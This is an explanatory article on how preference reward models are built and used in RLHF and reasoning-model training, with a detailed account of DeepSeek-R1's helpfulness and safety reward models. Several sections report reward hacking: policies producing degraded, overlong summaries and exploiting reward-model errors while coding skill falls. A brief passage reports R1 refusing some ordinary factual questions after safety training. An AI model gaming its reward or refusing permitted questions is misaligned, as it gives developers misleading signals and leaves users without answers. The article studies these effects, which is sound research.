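# Preference reward models in place of full RLHF for reasoning models: how they are built and what is known about them

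## What a preference reward model is and what it replaces

A preference reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them. When developers train the language model, it answers a request, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The language model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. The preference labels used to train the reward model can come from people or from another AI model acting as judge.

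Preference reward models became standard through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned raw text predictors into assistants. They are now also used to train reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working before they answer. Most of that training uses problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and does not need a model of human preferences. Developers still rely on one for requests such as essays or advice. Whether preference reward models are taking the place of RLHF depends on which part of RLHF is meant.

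### The RLHF pipeline

OpenAI worked out much of the method on a single task, summarising posts from the forum Reddit. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid people to pick the better of two summaries and gathered 64,832 comparisons. They trained a reward model to predict the picks, then used reinforcement learning to train a summarising model to score highly on it. With a summarising model of 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), people preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

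Two years later OpenAI applied the recipe to whatever its customers typed in. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the result InstructGPT and described three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
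2. Reward modelling. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the method extracts many comparisons from each sitting. A second model learned to predict which answer of a pair the contractors would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning. The policy answered some 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels at all. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy.

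The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The "full RLHF pipeline" consists of supervised fine-tuning, then training a reward model on many human comparisons, then long reinforcement learning against that model.

People do their work in the first two steps. After that, the reward model scores outputs in their place, so the policy can train on far more outputs than people could judge. OpenAI's plain-language account of its summarisation project, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that the policy generated about a million summaries for scoring.

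A reward model is a proxy trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of texts. The same account reports that as OpenAI trained policies to maximize the score more strongly, people eventually judged the summaries to be worse. One summary of a post by a 28-year-old asking whether it was too late to take up gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and gets worse. Raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage is called *reward hacking*. A milder form also appeared, in which the policies drifted to the longest length the task allowed, since the people comparing summaries tended to prefer longer ones.

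To hold this back, the pipeline charges the policy for moving away from its starting point. In the summarisation work the full reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y\mid x)}$$

where *r* is the reward model's score, the fraction compares the probability of the answer under the current policy with its probability under the supervised model from which training began, and β sets the strength of the charge. The usual name for the subtracted term is a KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. It keeps some variety in the policy's answers, and it keeps those answers close to the sort of text on which the reward model learned to judge.

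### From comparisons to scores

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either a mark, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. The bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score and ties the chance of winning a comparison to the difference between scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

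The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answer A has a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the model predicts a 0.73 probability that people will choose A. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5.

Training runs this backwards. The reward model starts with more or less arbitrary scores, and for every labelled pair a loss measures how badly it predicted the label:

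$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the labeller chose A in the example, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller chose B, which the model gave a probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, and the gradient on the scores is about 2.7 times as large for the less likely choice, B, as for A.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A reward of 1.5 therefore has no meaning until one knows what other answers to the same prompt receive. Both OpenAI teams had to choose a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with the contractors' own answers.

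The formula also makes a strong assumption about people. If A beats B with probability 0.73 and B beats C with probability 0.73, the scores of A and C differ by 2, so A must beat C with probability 0.88. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Nathan Lambert's textbook, lists ways real preferences can depart from this pattern: they drift during labelling, depend on framing, are sometimes circular, and have several dimensions that the score reduces to one. Preferences also differ between people. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four fifths of the contractors and tested them on the rest, the models predicted the unseen contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the contractors whose labels they had learned from. A reward model can therefore get about three comparisons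 in ten wrong even when it is nearly as reliable as a second labeller.

### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks don't need a preference reward model. A program can compare the final answer to a math problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. The open training project *Tulu 3* (2024) gave this approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that returns a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists formal proofs, factual questions with answers in a database, and games with a winner as suitable domains.

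Reasoning models rely on this method. The Chinese company DeepSeek described the best-known demonstration in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It rewarded a preliminary model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, only for giving a correct final answer and for putting its working between the prescribed tags, and did not show it how to reason. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training, while its *reasoning trace*, the text it writes before the final answer, grew much longer. DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models in this training because it had seen policies hack them at large scale, and because retraining the reward models to keep up takes computing power.

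A checking function can be fooled too. Code may pass a thin set of tests and still be wrong, and *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) lists hand-designed reward functions among the things that policies hack. But the target is still correct code, so better tests fix the problem. No such tests exist for the quality of an essay. A program can verify that the essay has fewer than 500 words or avoids a forbidden term, and *Tulu 3* used checkable constraints of that kind. A program cannot verify that the argument persuades, or that a piece of advice suits the person who asked for it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says the core reason for collecting preference data is that nobody can write the desired behaviour down as a formula to optimise.

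Before 2020, the standard automatic score for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words that a machine's summary shares with a human one. Stiennon and colleagues optimised some summaries for ROUGE and others for their reward model, and human judges preferred those optimised for the reward model. This is fairly direct evidence that a computable rule can be a worse guide to open-ended writing than a learned model of what readers like, even though the learned model makes mistakes.

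Open-ended writing is also a common use of language models. When the InstructGPT contractors sorted a sample of prompts from 2022 customers, about 57% were open-ended generation or brainstorming and about 18% were classification or question answering. People now use language models far more for programming, but DeepSeek still reported that training R1-Zero only on reasoning problems left it limited at writing and open-domain questions. Developers bring back the preference reward model for requests with no checkable answer, called *general prompts*.

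### Forms of reward model

The reward models of 2020 and 2022 were *scalar*. Their builders took a language model and replaced the part that predicts the next word with a small output layer that emits a single number, with no explanation. A *generative* reward model instead reads the prompt and the answer and writes a judgement, from which the training system extracts a score. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to get the score, using the probability the model assigns to the word that names the winner. Generating a judgement takes more computation than emitting a number, but it produces text that a person can inspect.

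A separate choice is how many answers the model evaluates at once. *Pairwise* scoring compares two answers and picks the better one, while *pointwise* scoring evaluates a single answer on its own. The same terms describe training, and a model can be trained one way and used the other. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, was trained on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss but scored each answer alone when used. A safety classifier trained on single answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe" is pointwise in both training and scoring.

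*Rubric* scoring gives the judge written criteria. For advice on asking for a pay rise, the criteria might be that the answer suggests evidence to bring, deals with a refusal, and invents no facts about the employer. The judge marks each item and the system adds up the marks. The InstructGPT contractors already filled in a similar form, with yes-or-no items on invented facts, ignored constraints and harmful advice, but Ouyang and colleagues used it to describe finished models and trained the reward model on the rankings.

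Some reward models judge correctness rather than preference. Zhong and colleagues separate these into *outcome* reward models, which estimate whether a solution is correct, and *process* reward models, which score each step of the working. Both are learned, so both are open to hacking. Other methods train the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. The best known of these is direct preference optimisation.

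### How GRPO uses the scores

The training algorithm makes an answer more or less likely according to its *advantage*, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as how good the answer is relative to the average. For example, a score of 2 is below average on an easy prompt where the policy usually gets 3, so the algorithm makes that answer less likely.

PPO estimates that average with another neural network, the value model, which learns to predict the reward to come at each point in the text. Training this extra model takes a lot of compute and memory. Lambert counts four models in a PPO run: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the starting policy for the KL penalty, and the value model. In the summarisation work, the value model was as large as the policy. The value model is also hard to train because it must make a prediction at every token (word fragment), while the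 reward model normally gives a score only at the end of the answer.

DeepSeek's researchers removed the value model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and uses the group itself as the yardstick. For a group of *G* answers with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

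where mean(*r*) is the average of the group's rewards and std(*r*) is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. Take four answers to one request for advice, with rewards of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation about 0.61. The advantages come to about 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. GRPO makes the top answer more likely and the two weakest less likely, while the average one exerts no pull of its own. It limits how far any single update can move the policy, and it applies the KL penalty as a separate term and not inside the reward.

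The formula works the same way wherever the rewards come from. If a checking function marks one answer in four as correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. *DeepSeekMath* nevertheless describes GRPO as a particularly good fit for reward models that learn from comparisons. Their scores are meaningful only relative to those of other answers to the same prompt, and GRPO uses them only in that way. Adding 10 to all four rewards in the example would leave every advantage unchanged.

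Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify trivial differences in reward. If the four rewards were 1.02, 1.01, 1.005 and 1.005, the advantages would again be 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. A checking function never produces such a near-tie, but a scalar reward model can produce one for any prompt on which the answers are about equally good, and GRPO will then train on the model's noise as strongly as on a clear difference in quality. Pairwise judging requires more judgements than pointwise scoring. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question in training R1. Scoring such a group pointwise takes 16 judgements, while comparing every pair takes 120.

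### Three meanings of "replacement"

Reinforcement learning against a preference reward model is RLHF in the broad sense, and it is the third step of InstructGPT. A reasoning model trained partly on preference scores has therefore been trained with RLHF in that sense, whichever algorithm updated its weights. The developer may have replaced something narrower, and there are three candidates for what that is.

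An AI judge can replace the human labellers by comparing the answers, and the reward model then learns from the judge's choices. Zhong and colleagues trace this practice, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, to work by Bai and colleagues in 2022, who mixed AI labels for harmlessness with human labels for helpfulness. AI labels are attractive because they cost less, strong language models agree fairly well with human judges, and AI judges might be able to handle tasks too hard for people to evaluate. DeepSeek used its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to produce the helpfulness labels for R1. This approach keeps the reward model and the reinforcement learning but removes the direct link to human opinion, and any habitual bias of the judge passes into the scores.

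Replacing PPO's value model saves compute but does not change where the reward comes from. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model, which the researchers kept retraining in one variant as the policy improved. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which predates R1, also describes GRPO without a value model and credits it with bringing the model closer to human preferences. *Tulu 3* used PPO with verifiable rewards. GRPO is therefore an alternative to PPO, not to RLHF, and either algorithm can use rewards based on human preferences, AI preferences or unit tests.

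The remaining candidate is the central place of preference training in the whole process. In InstructGPT, all of the reinforcement learning optimised a preference score. In R1, that score entered only near the end, after long training on checkable problems. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk from November 2026, describes how training recipes changed: three stages modelled on InstructGPT in 2022 and 2023, extra stages and verifiable rewards in 2024, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning as the centrepiece in 2025, and many specialist models trained and merged into one in 2026. Lambert also reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that training after the initial text-prediction phase rose from 5% to 55% of the combined computing of Anthropic and OpenAI between early 2024 and late 2026. These estimates do not separate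 preference rewards from verifiable ones, so preference training could have shrunk as a share of the total while growing in absolute terms. Lambert notes that current training still relies heavily on language models as graders wherever answers cannot be verified.

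## What DeepSeek disclosed about the reward models behind R1

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it described the preference reward models in one paragraph of the preprint *DeepSeek-R1*, fewer than 200 words long. DeepSeek wrote that it had built on the pipeline of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, and used the reward models in a second round of reinforcement learning, after the long training on checkable problems. It scored helpfulness on the final answer alone and harmlessness on both the reasoning trace and the final answer. The paragraph did not give the size of the datasets, the origin of the labels, the design of the reward models or the number of training steps.

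Most of those facts came out in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. That version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes how DeepSeek built both reward models and when it used them, and its supplement adds the full labelling prompt and a chart of reward hacking. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team responded to reviewers by clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, welcomed the precedent because it is hard for outsiders to evaluate a system's risks if its developer keeps the process private. DeepSeek later expanded the preprint along the same lines.

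### The DeepSeek-V3 reward model

DeepSeek-V3 is a chat model from December 2024 that answers without a long reasoning trace. DeepSeek trained it from the same base model as R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3's reinforcement learning used rules to check mathematics answers and code, and a learned reward model for everything else. If a question had a free-form reference answer, which a rule could not match, the reward model judged whether the response agreed with it. If there was no reference answer, as in creative writing, the reward model judged the response using only the question and the response itself.

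DeepSeek trained this reward model from a supervised fine-tuned version of V3. Each example in the preference data included a reward and a chain of thought, the written reasoning that led to the reward. DeepSeek says the written reasoning made the reward model more reliable and less open to reward hacking on some tasks, but it gives no figures.

DeepSeek also had V3 judge its own answers to open-ended questions several times and used the votes as feedback. It traces this approach to constitutional AI, in which a developer writes down principles and a model applies them. DeepSeek tested V3's judgement on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. V3 picked the better answer 87.0% of the time, and 89.6% of the time when DeepSeek took the majority of six votes. The best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the comparison scored 86.7% and 88.7%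 with single judgements.

Accuracy varied considerably by type of pair. On easy chat pairs, V3 was right 96.9% of the time with or without voting. On difficult chat pairs, it was right 79.8% of the time, or 82.6% with voting. Voting helped most on reasoning pairs, where it raised accuracy from 84.3% to 89.2%. Taking six votes removes some random error, but it will mostly repeat any consistent wrong preference V3 has.

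For R1, DeepSeek did this kind of judging before reinforcement learning. V3 generated written reasoning as it labelled the preference data, and DeepSeek then trained a separate model to reproduce the outcome as a single number. This saves computation during reinforcement learning, but the answers the policy trains on have no written judgement.

V3's supervised data for mathematics, code and logic came from an early internal version of R1. V3 then supplied the preferences for the released R1.

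### Building the helpfulness model

DeepSeek collected requests that did not call for reasoning, some from public datasets and some from users who had agreed to share their data. Each request came with two candidate answers. Guo and colleagues describe the rest of the process in enough detail to follow it step by step:

1. DeepSeek-V3 compares the two answers, using the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.
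2. V3 repeats the comparison until it has made four judgements. The order of the answers is random each time, because language models acting as judges tend to favour an answer for its position.
3. DeepSeek averages the four judgements and keeps the pair only if the scores differ by more than 1.
4. DeepSeek balances the dataset so that preferred and rejected answers have comparable lengths overall.

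This left 66,000 pairs.

The supplement prints the full judging prompt, which tells V3 to write its own answer to the request before looking at the candidates. V3 then compares both candidates with its own answer and corrects any mistakes. Next it considers whether each candidate is helpful, relevant and concise, then whether it is creative if the request calls for it, and finally whether it leaves out anything important. If the request is ambiguous, V3 should treat a clarifying question as more helpful than an answer based on a guess. V3 ends with one of five verdicts: the first candidate is significantly or slightly better, the second is significantly or slightly better, or the two are roughly tied.

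DeepSeek has not published how it turned these verdicts into numbers. The example below uses assumed values of 2 points for "significantly better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a tie, with a minus sign when the verdict favors the other response. A user asks for a message declining a wedding invitation, and the candidates are a warm note and a stiff one. V3 might judge them as follows.

| Judgement | Place of the warm note | Verdict | Points for the warm note |
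|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | First answer significantly better | +2 |
| 2 | Second | Second answer slightly better | +1 |
| 3 | First | First answer significantly better | +2 |
| 4 | Second | Tie | 0 |

The average is 1.25, so DeepSeek keeps the pair and marks the warm note as preferred. If the third verdict had been only "slightly better", the average would have been exactly 1 and DeepSeek would have dropped the pair. On this assumed scale, slight preferences alone are never enough to keep a pair, even if all four judgements agree. But if a strong verdict counted as 3 points, one strong verdict, two slight ones and a tie would average 1.25, and DeepSeek would keep the pair.

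Random ordering only partly protects against position bias. Suppose a judge always rates the first answer significantly better. If the order is drawn independently each time, the warm note comes first in all four judgements, or second in all four, one time in eight, and the pair passes the filter with a meaningless label. Otherwise the verdicts at least partly cancel, the average is no more than 1 in either direction, and the pair is dropped. Alternating the order, with two judgements each way, would have removed the remaining eighth as well.

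Balancing the lengths guards against the drift towards long answers that OpenAI saw in its summarisation work. If preferred answers are usually longer, a reward model can predict most labels from length alone. Balancing the whole dataset removes that shortcut on average, but length could still predict the label within one type of request, for example if the preferred answer tends to be longer for stories and shorter for emails.

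The filter on score differences also has a drawback: it makes the labels cleaner by discarding pairs with close scores, but the groups of answers that GRPO compares presumably contain many answers of similar quality. The helpfulness model therefore has to make finer distinctions than those it was trained on.

DeepSeek built the scalar reward model by adding a *reward head* to the architecture of R1, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. A reward model this large uses up much of the memory that GRPO saves by doing without PPO's value model. DeepSeek trained it for one epoch with a pairwise loss, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶. That comes to about 258 updates if each batch held 256 pairs. DeepSeek limited training examples to 8,192 tokens but set no limit when the model later scored answers. The difference probably mattered little,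 because the model scores only final answers, and R1's averaged 689 tokens on Arena-Hard.

### Whose preferences these are

The helpfulness model learned to predict which answer V3 would pick when given the Arena-Hard prompt. Guo and colleagues write that the reward models "capture human preferences", but no person compares two answers in the labelling process they describe.

People influenced the result less directly. Real users wrote some of the requests, and the designers of Arena-Hard chose the criteria. Human annotators also checked the answers to non-reasoning questions in V3's supervised data. In R1's training, DeepSeek's annotators worked mostly on examples for the policy to imitate. They rewrote some reasoning traces in a more conversational style, checked other traces that a language model rewrote to match, and verified outputs for general requests such as writing.

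Much of R1's behaviour on general requests comes from V3. DeepSeek trained R1's writing partly on V3's supervised data, and then against a reward model trained on V3's judgments. If V3 is biased toward a certain tone or layout, both steps pass that bias on to R1. Even a small set of human comparisons would have provided an independent check.

DeepSeek also used V3 as a generative reward model for correctness when selecting supervised training examples for reasoning. It could not check every answer with a rule, so for some problems it gave V3 the question, a reference answer and R1's attempt, and V3 labelled the attempt correct or incorrect. These labels are easy to confuse with V3's preference labels, but they had no part in the preference scores.

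### The safety model

DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts, each paired with a model-written answer labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under its predefined guidelines. Guo and colleagues do not specify whether people or a model applied the labels. Training was pointwise, and the other settings matched those of the helpfulness model.

One advantage of pointwise labels for safety is that a safe-or-unsafe label gives the score a fixed meaning that does not depend on the alternatives. A pairwise model learns only which answer is better, and the better of two dangerous answers is still dangerous. But the safety label does not record how useful an answer is. If someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a refusal is safe, and so is an answer that names the combinations to avoid and explains why. Both get the same label, so nothing in this training teaches the model to score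 the useful answer higher.

DeepSeek assigned every general prompt to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, so the policy received only one of the two scores for each prompt. The supplement counts 66,000 general prompts for helpfulness and 12,000 for safety. A request for a birthday poem, for example, would receive only a helpfulness score, while a request about explosives would receive only a safety score.

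The two reward models also score different parts of the output. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, which DeepSeek calls the summary. DeepSeek did this to judge how useful the response is to the user while interfering as little as possible with the reasoning. If the model had also scored the reasoning, the policy could have earned reward by making it look tidy or confident.

The helpfulness reward still affects the trace, because GRPO computes one advantage for the whole output and applies it to every token, including those in the trace. Reasoning that tends to lead to answers that score well becomes more likely, whatever it looks like, but the helpfulness model cannot directly reward the appearance of the reasoning.

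The safety reward model reads the reasoning trace and the final answer together, so it puts direct pressure on what the trace contains. DeepSeek wanted to catch harmful content wherever it arose, and users of R1 can read the trace, so dangerous instructions there would be as available as in the answer. A trace that works through a dangerous procedure could earn a low score even if the policy then declines to share it and gives a harmless final answer.

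### Four hundred steps at the end of training

The preference rewards entered late in a process with four stages. DeepSeek gave names to the models that came out of the first three:

1. Supervised fine-tuning of the base model on several thousand examples with readable reasoning traces produced R1 Dev1.
2. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers produced R1 Dev2.
3. DeepSeek collected correct solutions from the stage-two model, added general data such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the original base model afresh on about 800,000 examples. The result was R1 Dev3.
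4. A second round of reinforcement learning, on reasoning problems and general prompts, produced R1.

In the last stage the reward had three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

The reasoning part of the reward came from the same kind of rules as before. The general part was the score from one of the two reward models plus a reward for correct format. The language part was the share of words in the trace that were in the target language, so a 1,000-word trace with 50 words in the wrong language would earn 0.95.

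That last term, the language reward, is also a preference reward, but DeepSeek could write it as a formula. Without it, R1's traces tended to mix English and Chinese. DeepSeek reports in the supplement that, in a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward kept the language of traces consistent, left performance on mathematics about the same and slightly lowered performance on code. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the output easier to read.

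The formula has no weights, so the balance between the parts depends on how much each varies among answers to the same prompt. If two answers differ by 1 point in helpfulness and by 0.02 in language consistency, GRPO will respond almost entirely to helpfulness.

The fourth stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added the general prompts and preference rewards only for the last 400. R1-Zero, by comparison, trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps. Guo and colleagues explain that more steps with the preference reward may lead to reward hacking.

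The published settings allow an estimate of how much preference training this was. Each step in the earlier reinforcement learning stage used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers apiece, and Guo and colleagues report that the last stage kept most of the earlier settings. If the batch stayed at 32 questions, 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions and 204,800 answers. The number of general prompts must have been lower, because reasoning problems shared the same steps. Even 12,800 would be only about a sixth of the 78,000 general prompts that DeepSeek had collected, and less than half the number used to train InstructGPT's policy.

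DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 for this stage because higher values led to incoherent text. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into each choice of word.

The short duration probably did more than the KL penalty to prevent hacking. In the summarisation work and in InstructGPT, the penalty tied the policy to a fixed starting model. In the earlier reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so that the policy could move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. This is useful when the reward is reliable. If DeepSeek kept the same schedule in the last stage, the penalty limited how quickly the policy could drift but set no firm limit on how far.

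### Results at each stage

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage. Two of the benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, measure open-ended answers. In both, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline model's, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. AlpacaEval corrects for length, and DeepSeek showed the judge only the final answers. IF-Eval checks whether an answer follows explicit instructions about format. AIME and Codeforces test competition mathematics and competitive programming. Chinese SimpleQA asks short factual questions.

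| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 Dev1 | R1 Dev2 | R1 Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (%) | 66.4 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |

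During the last stage of training, the model's scores on two open-ended benchmarks rose from 62.1 to 87.6 (AlpacaEval) and from 75.6 to 92.3 (Arena-Hard). DeepSeek-V3, whose judgments had defined the model's reward, scored 70.0 and 85.5, so the model began the stage behind it and finished well ahead on both benchmarks. This is possible because recognising a better answer is often easier than writing one.

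The table compares complete stages, so the gain in the last stage can't be credited entirely to the reward models. That stage began with 1,300 steps of purely rule-based training, and rule-based rewards stayed in use during the final 400 steps, when the preference rewards were added. The rule-based rewards clearly had some effect, because the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than in any earlier stage. The table doesn't include a checkpoint from step 1,300, just before the preference rewards were added, which would have separated the two influences.

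Some indirect evidence suggests that the reward models helped. The earlier round of reinforcement learning used rule-based rewards without preference scores, and it changed the open-ended benchmarks very little. Between Dev1 and Dev2, AlpacaEval rose by 5.7 points and Arena-Hard fell by 3.8. Guo and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning has a limited effect on benchmarks of user preference. If the same was true in the last stage, most of the later gain came from the general prompts and their rewards. That is a reasonable guess, but the last stage started from Dev3, which had been trained on a much larger amount of general data.

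The Arena-Hard gain is also harder to interpret because DeepSeek labeled the preference data using Arena-Hard's judging prompt. The reward model learned to predict V3's choices under that prompt, and the benchmark then measured GPT-4 Turbo's choices under a very similar procedure. Some of the gain could come from a closer fit to the prompt's criteria.

That is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Arena-Hard did not improve more than AlpacaEval, which has its own prompt. On both benchmarks, the score rose about two thirds of the way from its earlier value to 100. Because both use the same judge, the comparison cannot rule out a broader version of the problem, in which the policy learned to produce what language models in general rate highly.

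On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, R1 tied for first place with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental Gemini model a week after its release, in a ranking that corrects for length and formatting. This shows that people liked R1's answers too, but because the ranking covers only the finished model, it doesn't show which training stage was responsible.

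Accuracy on Chinese SimpleQA went the other way, falling from 66.9% to 63.7% in the last stage, below V3's 68.0%. In the January preprint, DeepSeek attributed R1's shortfall against V3 mainly to R1 refusing some of the questions after safety training, and estimated that it would otherwise have scored over 70%. The published tables have no result for R1 without safety training, so DeepSeek's estimate is the only evidence for the size of the effect. Safety training plausibly lowered the score, since the safety reward model did not score whether an answer was useful.

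### Reward hacking and the limits DeepSeek drew

DeepSeek observed reward hacking with the helpfulness model and published one chart of it. Over about 700 training steps, the reward model's score rises, on an axis from 3 to 5, while the share of Codeforces problems solved at the first attempt falls, on an axis from 28% to 36%. DeepSeek attributes this to systematic errors in the reward model, which the policy learns to exploit.

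The chart is good evidence that long training against this reward model damages reasoning. It is weaker evidence of hacking in the strict sense, where answers score higher while people like them less. OpenAI's summarisation study used human judges to test for that. Codeforces measures programming, and a policy could lose some programming skill simply because its training had shifted toward essays and advice. The distinction may not have mattered much to DeepSeek, which needed to know when preference training began to harm a reasoning model. A drop in the Codeforces score was an easy way to detect this, and the score did not depend on a reward model.

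The released R1 had no overall loss of this kind, since its Codeforces rating rose in the last stage. Either 400 steps were too few to do harm, or the rule-based training in the same stage offset the harm.

DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks during R1's reinforcement learning, because of the risk of reward hacking and the extra resources needed to retrain the model. It had also tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and gives three reasons for abandoning them. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, DeepSeek considers reward hacking inevitable once a learned model supplies the reward. It still found process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers, where the policy is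 not trained on the score and so cannot learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

In the supplement, DeepSeek names two kinds of reward that have held up against hacking: rules, and language models that compare an answer with a known correct one. The second kind works well when the correct answer is a phrase or a single sentence, but it does not extend to long or open-ended writing, where there is no agreed answer to compare with. The helpfulness model has no reference answer either, which therefore separates it from the learned judges that resisted hacking.

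DeepSeek responded by relying on supervised fine-tuning for most of what R1 learned about open-ended tasks. The 800,000 examples in the third stage included about 178,000 general ones, and DeepSeek then made a brief adjustment with reinforcement learning on preferences. Guo and colleagues describe longer reinforcement learning on writing and similar tasks as an open problem, and hope that a more robust reward model will make it possible.

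## What later reports from DeepSeek and other developers disclose

R1's helpfulness model gave each answer a single score, but DeepSeek soon moved away from that design. By December 2025 it scored general prompts with a model that judged answers against written criteria, and in April 2026 it used the policy itself as the judge. DeepSeek also published less about each new design. For R1 it eventually released the judging prompt, the dataset sizes and the number of steps, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) has one sentence on the reward for general tasks and a short passage on search.

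### Separate criteria for each prompt

DeepSeek-V3.2 is a reasoning model that can also work as an *agent*, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as web search or a code interpreter. For general tasks, DeepSeek used a generative reward model and gave every prompt its own rubric. R1's helpfulness labels had come from V3, which used the same judging prompt for every request.

DeepSeek has not published an example of its rubrics, and it does not state who or what wrote them or which model did the judging. For a request such as a three-minute eulogy for a grandfather who kept bees, a model could use a rubric to check whether the speech mentions the bees, runs to about 400 words and avoids inventing events in the man's life. A model can judge these points more consistently than whether the speech is helpful, relevant and concise, which are the criteria in a general judging prompt.

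A rubric only covers what its writer thought of. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a rubric that omits an important requirement can produce a misleading reward even when the written judgement reads well, and that policies may exploit such gaps, so higher rubric scores need not mean better answers. The eulogy rubric above has no item for whether the speech is moving, so a flat speech could earn full marks. More items would help, but nobody can list everything that makes a eulogy good.

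DeepSeek also used rubrics in training V3.2 to search the web. Most of the search questions had answers that another agent could verify. DeepSeek added requests from its existing helpfulness data, keeping those where searching measurably improved the response. A generative reward model scored the responses on several dimensions of quality. The report lists about 85,000 agent tasks, including 50,275 for search, but does not give the number of general prompts.

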